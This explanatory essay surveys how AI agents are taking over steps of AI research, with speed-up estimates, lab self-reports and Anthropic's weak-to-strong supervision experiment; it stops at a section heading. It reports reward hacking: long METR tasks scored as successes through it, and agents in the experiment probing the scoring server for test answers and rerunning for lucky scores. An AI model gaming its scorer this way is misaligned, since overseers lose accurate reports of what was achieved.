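# How automating AI research changes what researchers work on and how they train

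## The steps of AI research and which of them agents now do

Research on artificial intelligence is largely experimental. A researcher has an idea about how to build, train or test a model, writes code to try it, runs the code on a cluster of processors and checks whether the results changed. People did nearly all of this themselves as recently as 2023, but by late 2026 they were handing much of it to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. A researcher types a request, and the agent edits files, starts programs, reads the error messages and tries again.

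Agents now do far more of some parts of AI research than others, and anyone deciding what to research, how to learn research or whom to hire needs to know which. A research project involves choosing a question, designing a test, writing code, running it, analysing the result, judging what it shows and writing it up. Researchers rarely go through these steps just once and in order, because a surprising result sends them back to the code or the question.

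Before agents, the steps of AI research took very unequal amounts of time. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities on behalf of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Six stressed how much a project depends on its hypothesis and plan, but described those parts as quick. Coding and debugging took most of the time. One interviewee estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding hours, counting everything after the program first fails to work. The sample is tiny, but all eight agreed that the engineering was slow.

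### One project, step by step

One of the sample tasks that Owen showed his interviewees is a good project to follow. Language models have a component called attention that compares every word of a text with every other word, which takes 64 million comparisons for a text of 8,000 words. Sparse attention skips most of them. If the model compares each word with only 500 others, it makes 4 million comparisons. The project is to measure how much accuracy the model loses by skipping the rest.

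In 2023 a researcher arrived at that question by reading papers, talking to colleagues and concluding that long texts took too much computation to process and that this could still be reduced. An agent in late 2026 can gather and summarise the papers and list twenty candidate projects on request, but those projects may not be worth doing. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 and found that models still can't judge novelty reliably, and that machine-generated ideas often get weaker once somebody implements them.

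Then comes the design of the test: which model to modify, which texts to use, what to compare against, how many repeat runs it takes to tell a real difference from luck. Owen's interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this is, and Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, the full report on the same conversations, rated it "unclear". An agent can now draft such a plan from a short request, for a person to correct. It can also do the dull preliminary of reproducing somebody else's published result as a baseline. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a paper and asks it to rerun everything. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

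Writing the code used to be the longest step. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, recounts that the best models of 2023 could manage only jobs that take a person a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug. Now the agent writes, tests and repairs the new attention code, and the delays come at other steps. At Anthropic, human review of agent-written code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

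Running the experiment uses compute, the processor time needed to train and test AI models. In 2023, a researcher would submit the job, check the logs before bed and restart whatever had crashed by morning. Owen's interviewees thought this monitoring was repetitive and fairly easy to automate, and they seem to have been right. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses agents in its own research, lists monitoring runs and technical help among the uses that grew notably between January and August 2026. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. But agents don't make the processors faster, so if the modified model needs two days of training, it still takes two days. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

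Suppose the agent reports that the sparse model is exactly as accurate as the original. This could be a discovery, or it could mean that the new code never switched on and the model ran full attention all along. Kong and colleagues describe failures of this kind, in which code runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees worried about the opposite case, in which an agent reports that a method failed and the researcher has to decide whether to drop the method or suspect the agent. Agents can compute the averages, draw the plots and draft an interpretation, but the interviewees rated deciding whether to believe that interpretation among the hardest things to automate, together with choosing a research direction. The 2026 survey makes much the same distinction.

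Agents can now write papers very cheaply. Kong and colleagues cite The AI Scientist, which generates complete papers for roughly $15 each, and FARS, which produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running. They also report that fully autonomous systems do not yet consistently meet the acceptance standards of major venues. A finished-looking paper is therefore now weak evidence that the earlier research steps were done well.

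### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, typically 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may take far less. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the standard series of these measurements.

The length of task a researcher can give an agent depends on the success rate they need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. So a researcher could give one of those models a day and a half of sparse-attention work and expect it to succeed about half the time. To get a usable result four times in five, the researcher had to cut the work into pieces of an hour or two.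 METR judged that the companies' internal models already had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours, and stronger models have come out since.

Results at the long end of the scale are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. First, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Second, the tasks leave out work that is hard to turn into a benchmark, and a good deal of research is work of this kind. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning one small model, which suits a benchmark, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

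### Small choices and large ones

Research taste is skill at choosing questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. These choices vary widely in size. In the sparse-attention project, a small choice is whether to next try 250 neighbours or 1,000, test a second dataset, or repeat a run with a different random seed. A large choice is whether to work on attention at all, or when to abandon it.

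Models now seem to be competitive with people at small decisions, such as what to do next in a research session. Anthropic compared the next step that a model proposed in research sessions with the step that the human took. According to gentic.news, its best model had the better proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic was measuring its own models on its own staff's work, so there is some reason to doubt the exact figures, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss.

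The large choices in research are not necessarily the next to be automated. A next step succeeds or fails within days, so anyone can score it. It may take two years to learn whether a question was worth two years of work, and even then no one can see what the same researcher would have achieved by choosing differently. Anthropic still counts choosing which problems matter, and seeing when an approach is a dead end, as the human advantage "for now". King (2026), who has built robot scientists since the 2000s, says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people remain better at finding questions that are important rather than merely tractable, though he offers this as a judgement and has not measured it.

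OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction. That is weaker evidence that people do the planning, because planning takes little time. Owen's interviewees also spent little of their own time on it, which doesn't mean they left it to someone else.

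People disagree most about decisions that fall between choosing a next step and setting a direction. Epoch AI gives the example of deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, which commits a lot of compute based on small trials. A wrong decision can be expensive for the laboratory.

### Why juniors wrote the code

If ideas are quick and implementation is slow, an obvious way to organise a research group is for a senior person to supply the idea and a junior researcher (a student, fellow, assistant or new hire still learning to work independently) to spend months implementing it. Owen's full report briefly mentions this arrangement, giving the example of someone executing an adviser's project idea. The division was never strict, since his interviewees kept coding and debugging as they became more senior, while also taking on planning and management.

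The months that students spent getting methods to work produced results and also taught the students about research. A student who spends a month getting sparse attention to work learns that a one-line mistake can produce a misleadingly good score, that the method behaves differently on short texts, and perhaps that the adviser's second idea was better than the first. The group didn't have to arrange this training separately, because it needed the code anyway. It is unclear whether the work itself builds judgement or whether judgement just tends to develop during those hours.

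Agents are good at the work usually given to research interns. The Information reported in July 2026 that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI sells the model, so Brown has an interest in its reputation. Even if he is right, his comparison covers only the work an intern does now. An intern whose code is slightly worse than the model's may be running projects two years later, and a group that compares the two on code alone would miss that potential.

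### What the laboratories report about themselves

Owen also asked his eight interviewees for five-year forecasts. Two expected agents to implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work, judging by how they said they spent their time. Two expected modest help, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between. Interviewees disagreed even about the sparse-attention task. One said that an agent able to do it would automate 60% of his or her time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of many months. All eight agreed that automation would concentrate on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, they appear to have been right that implementation would be automated first. The optimists seem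 to have been closer on how fast this would happen, if the laboratories' reports about their own work are anywhere near accurate.

Anthropic's account uses a scale that Epoch AI published in June 2026 with a list of more than sixty research tasks. At level 0, AI adds nothing, and at level 1 it is occasionally convenient. At level 2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

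In the sparse-attention project, a researcher at level 3 asks the agent for the new code, then a training script, then the plots, and decides what to do after each. At level 4, the researcher asks how much performance sparse attention would lose on long documents, and steps in when the agent's work strays from that question.

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to the index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Excluding the 26% that Claude led, this leaves roughly two-thirds of the work at the "collaborates" level, with a person close by. The index rates work by how much of it the AI does, so the 26% does not measure time saved or the share of researchers replaced.

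Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too big to be an artefact of the rating, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

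On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does clearly specified research jobs "under human direction". Some of these jobs would keep an experienced person busy for a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure includes all the time agents spent running, whether or not the work was useful.

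The definition's phrase "under human direction" can cover a lot of human involvement. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, much less than a few days, and found that more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks. It also excludes sessions whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine, which may well be the interesting ones in research. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

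The index has not changed since August. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure on 17 October. Newer evidence comes from METR, an outside organization that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace. It says human researchers remain in control, and much of the acceleration comes from people using AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

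Outside readers can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

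## Measuring how much faster an idea can be tested

A speed-up is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a speed-up of 2 halves the time. An agent that writes a day's worth of code in an hour speeds up the coding eightfold, but the whole project may end only a little sooner. Someone deciding how many ideas to try this year needs the speed-up for the whole project. Published speed-ups range from below 1, where AI slowed people down, to well above 12, and most are for work smaller than a whole project.

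### The arithmetic of a whole project

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers devised to work out how much extra processors speed up a program, gives the speed-up of the whole from the speed-up of a part:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole project, p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI accelerates (between 0 and 1), and s is the speed-up of that part. The denominator is the project's new duration as a share of the original. It adds the time for the unaccelerated part, which is still 1 − p, to the time for the accelerated part, which is now p/s.

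Suppose that a project like the sparse-attention one takes 20 working days without AI. The days and speed-ups here are illustrative.

| Step | Days without AI | Speed-up | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Waiting for compute | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Analysing results | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Thinking and writing up | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole project | 20 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

With faster coding alone, p is 0.5 and s is 10, so S is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8, and the project takes 11 days. Speeding up the analysis as well raises S to 1/(0.35 + 0.05 + 0.03), or 2.3. Even if agents did the coding and analysis instantly, the waiting and thinking would still take 7 days, which limits the speed-up to 2.9 unless agents shorten those too.

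Coding has fallen from half of the project's time to about an eighth, while waiting for compute has risen from a fifth to nearly half. Halving the wait would save two days, which is more than the total time still spent on coding and analysis.

The formula leaves out work that the agent creates, such as checking its code. If the researcher spends two days on that, the project takes 10.6 days and the speed-up falls to 1.9. The formula also counts waiting as lost time, though a researcher can work on something else while the processors run. The days that need a person fall from 16 to 4.6, a speed-up of 3.5. With these tools, a researcher can therefore test one idea 2.3 times as fast and, with enough processors for overlapping projects, get through a list of ideas up to 3.5 times as fast. The lower figure is the relevant one for a student with a deadline in three weeks.

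To apply this to real work, a researcher has to log the hours spent on each step, including those spent checking and redoing the agent's work. The time the project would have taken without AI is harder to measure, because nobody does the same project twice. Every study has to estimate that time indirectly, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they estimate it.

### Fast tasks

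An expert's guess is the simplest substitute for measuring the speedup. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes giving Gemini Flash 3 preview, a Google model, a basic description of some machine-learning experiments and pointers to the documentation. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs. Raffel says this took fifteen minutes and cost under $1, and that the same work would have taken him or a student a day or two.

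With eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of 32 to 64 times. But it would shorten the 20-day project by at most two days, so the whole project would speed up by at most about 1.1 times. Raffel's figure of a day or two is an estimate from experience, but he knows the job well and probably isn't off by a factor of ten. However, people tend to write up the tasks that went well, so the typical speed-up may be smaller.

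In March, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which runs one narrow kind of experiment without human involvement (Karpathy, 2026). An agent gets a single graphics processor and the training code of a small language model. It changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. Each experiment takes almost no human time, so the processor limits the pace. A more capable agent could choose better experiments but would not run many more overnight.

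The experiments are modest. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours in which the agent improved the score by 2.82%. Its biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. It also found an omission that skilled people had missed during months of tuning, so the 2.82% did not come from fixing obvious mistakes.

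Hernandez, who ran a small research project with agents, thinks autoresearch looks more like an automated search through settings than scientific discovery. He points out that one step in Karpathy's chart of the agent's progress was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only determines which random numbers a run starts from, so that gain was luck. An agent that tries a hundred changes a night and keeps whatever scores better will keep some lucky ones, so researchers who count experiments will overestimate how much they have learned.

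Anthropic's much-quoted factor of 52 measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research gets done. In a test Anthropic repeats for each new model, the model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

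Putting 52 into Amdahl's formula as the speed-up of coding would be a mistake, because Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The rise from 3 to 52 on identical code still shows that, within a year, models got much better at a task whose goal and scoring someone had set in advance.

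### Developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial that timed people instead of asking them. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speed-up factor of 0.84. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, recalls that the developers believed AI was making them faster. The tools have changed too much since then for the 19% figure to matter now, but the mistaken belief is a reason to distrust later surveys.

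The follow-up began in August 2025. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned against relying on them. The study covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Those are speed-ups of about 1.2 times and 1.04 times, and both confidence intervals include no effect.

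METR thinks the true effect was larger, because developers kept their most AI-friendly work out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Others would not join at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. A developer from the first trial had also withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

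The missing tasks may hide a sizeable speed-up, though perhaps not a doubling of speed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts with an overall speed-up of 6% and gets 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to lean high. This is one analyst's estimate for the tools of late 2025, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the speed-up from today's agents.

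METR also had the overlap problem from the 20-day project. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while their agents ran, and could not say how long either task had taken.

A research group could copy this design by writing down each task and what counts as finished, tossing a coin to decide whether AI is allowed, and logging the hours. It would probably have the same problem, since few people will agree to do a tedious two-day job by hand because of a coin toss. METR is considering fixed tasks that everyone does, and shorter, better-paid experiments. The fixed tasks would be easier for a research group to manage, but it would be timing work that nobody needed.

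### From code written to software released

Using company records avoids the problem of people refusing to give up their AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

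Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Some of that rise could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This gave a factor of 1.46, their main estimate. Two other methods gave average effects of adopting AI of only about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly distinguishable from no effect. He and colleagues argue that both methods understate a gain that grows with use.

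The gain seems to build slowly. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising over the following months, so a trial of a few weeks may miss most of the gain. The effect also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Research code is often new, so researchers may benefit more than developers who work on older code.

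The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses errors that nobody has noticed.

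Organisations that work on AI show part of the same pattern, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 of them. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request. Some of the measured speed-up therefore comes from less careful reading. This trade-off is worse in research than in most software, because of bugs like the sparse attention that never switched on.

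The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows the code further, to its release to users. It tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because too many non-adopters in the same year were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

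Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks and measure their strength as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At an elasticity of zero, each piece of code would need a fixed amount of human work before release. At a high elasticity, plentiful code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. At 0.25 it makes up for very little, and even unlimited code would raise releases by only a finite amount, much as the 20-day project stops at 2.9.

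Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data don't show which.

Neither study is about research. Research involves long waits for compute that ordinary software work mostly lacks, which would make the gain smaller, but it also produces a lot of code that nobody needs to maintain, which would make it larger. In research, the closest equivalent to a release is a finding that other researchers can build on, and none of these studies counts those.

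### What Anthropic's staff report and what METR measured

The widest spread of figures comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff with access to the best internal model estimated the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express's report on METR's investigation.

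According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave those polls almost no weight because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not equal the company's. METR based its own estimate, that the pace had doubled, on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR put the real acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

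The figures of twelve and 1.9 can both be roughly right. By Amdahl's formula, making about 52% of the process twelve times faster makes the whole process 1.9 times faster. This shows only that the two figures are compatible, because nobody knows whether 52% is the right share, and benchmark scores do not necessarily rise at the same rate as the research behind them.

Surveys also count work that people would never have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which no manager would have approved. The fixes were useful, but they did not make any other project finish four years sooner.

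The 1.9 estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi finds the acceleration obvious but concedes that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Even so, an outside group's estimate from model scores is better evidence than a Slack poll.

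### How long OpenAI's agents work without help

Agents would speed up a project more if they could handle longer parts of it, because the researcher would have fewer pieces to assign, check and combine. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam discusses data on this that OpenAI published for January to July 2026, which he reads as a sobering correction to the benchmarks. He reports that agents completed 86% of research tasks without human intervention when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the seven-month average, so Naam saw no increase over the year in the length of tasks agents could complete.

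Using newer data from OpenAI, Naam now finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length did grow between June and October, though much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. He puts it at about 16 minutes, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The equivalent figure from Google is about 9 minutes.

On METR's benchmark, strong models have an 80% time horizon of several hours. Part of the gap between this and OpenAI's figure comes from how the tasks are timed. METR bases task length on how long a good general programmer takes. A specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, so a three-hour benchmark task could take an OpenAI researcher 18 minutes. Naam acknowledges this, but he calculates a 33-fold gap between OpenAI's figure and the horizon that benchmark trends predict for its models, which is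 more than a tenfold difference in speed can explain. The rest is presumably because real requests are messier than benchmark tasks. Researchers may also hand over vaguer and harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the measured length down even as the agents saved more time.

An agent that can work unaided only for short stretches can still speed up research a lot. A researcher who has to correct an agent three times may still finish a four-hour task in under an hour. Naam's reading is therefore a good argument that agents cannot yet run research alone, but it does little to undermine METR's estimate that people who use them have roughly doubled their pace.

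### Whether compute becomes the limit

In the 20-day project, waiting for processors became the main delay even though the experiments stayed the same. In practice, people run more experiments when they don't have to write the code themselves, and some of those experiments need a lot of computing. Hernandez gave a coding agent a few lines of mathematics for a new way of drawing answers from a language model, and the agent built it and tested it on 500 maths problems. The method scored 74.6% and used 33 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) as another of his methods, which scored 78.4%. When the agent implemented a third method, from a published paper, the early versions ran out of memory on top-end processors because the agent had left on an option that stored unneeded data.

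Agents also use compute. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. In 2024, some of Owen's interviewees already expected that the compute needed to run agents, especially agents running their own experiments, might hold automation back.

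The supply of computing power may not keep up with demand. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but argues that the surplus behind recent progress is turning into a shortage. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they estimate that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents their argument alongside that of Naam, who expects faster progress to need exponentially more compute and money.

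METR provides the best evidence on the other side. It was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so the company made more progress with compute that was growing no faster than before. METR also saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this second finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. Training compute was still growing throughout, so the first finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

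Agents can also shorten the wait by making training code run faster, which is what Anthropic's test measures. Even a small part of the 52-fold gain would matter in real work. If an agent made the runs in the 20-day project twice as fast, the project would take 6.6 days and the speed-up would be 3.0, above the limit of 2.9 that applied when the wait was fixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has made many easy gains through persistence. If he is right, much of the coming progress may not need enormous experiments, though persistence in AI research usually means running more experiments.

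Whether attention or compute limits how fast ideas can be tested probably depends on the project. A researcher who tests prompts on an existing model, or trains tiny models for five minutes at a time, is likely to run out of attention before compute. Raffel hopes that agents will let researchers explore more ideas in parallel if compute is available, but for many university groups it isn't.

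## Handing a research problem to agents and checking the result

Agents save a researcher the most time when they take over a whole problem, including deciding what to try next. They can already do this for some outcome-gradable problems, which are research problems where a computer can score progress automatically. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses under sparse attention is close to outcome-gradable. Nobody knows how to write a program that scores answers to whether anyone should be working on attention, so that question is not outcome-gradable.

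*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts agree about whether the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is right, but they may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even without being able to write down the rule. Handing over a task becomes risky when people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think this happens when people use laboratory tests to predict how an advanced model will behave once it is in use.

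A research task that looks well defined often requires judgment calls. For example, an agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which misbehaviour to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Researchers who delegate the task often don't notice that they are leaving these decisions to the agent too.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

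Anthropic's April 2026 experiment is the best-documented case of agents taking over a research problem. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a capable model when the only teacher is a less capable one. It matters in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems that are better than them at most things.

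Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher labels the training examples, getting some of them wrong, and the student has to learn from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

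PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test examples. The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% right, the student reaches 65%, and the ceiling is 80%, so the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

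Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Wen and colleagues then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code and a server that returned the PGR of whatever it submitted. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. They gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight, and let it decide the rest. After five days and a combined 800 hours of agent time, the best PGR was 0.97. Model use and training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

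Most of the agents' methods are understandable. One estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the untrained student's predictions as additional evidence. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate with the improved student. This method reached 0.78. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

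The comparison with the two researchers makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. Two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, the researchers' time would cost $16,800, so the agents cost about as much in total but got much further. The researchers were also tuning old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. And the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test itself, so 0.97 is probably too high. The error can't be large, though, because the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems that weren't used to develop it.

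When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, chiefly having the student train on its own answers. They scored lower than agents given separate directions, though Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), puts their score at almost three times the human baseline. More guidance did not always help. In earlier trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment. They also did worse when given a long list of specific ideas written in advance.

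### Results outside the original test

Wen and colleagues then tested the two leading methods on new kinds of data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The methods scored 0.94 and 0.75 at judging whether mathematical answers were right. At judging computer code, the first scored 0.47, about double the human baseline, and the second made the student worse. The second method relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

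A trial at production scale was more disappointing. Anthropic applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and gained 0.5 points on its evaluation, which is within the noise. The company's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting one that had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues blame their crude way of extracting the untrained model's judgments and think a better version might work. The 0.97 result comes from two small models, and nobody has yet shown that the method helps with a large one.

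The agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some found regularities in the data that predicted the right answers without help from the teacher, some reran the same method until they got a lucky score, and some used the scoring server to learn about the test answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours, which would also have stopped most of the research. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

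### Ten problems and 28 researchers

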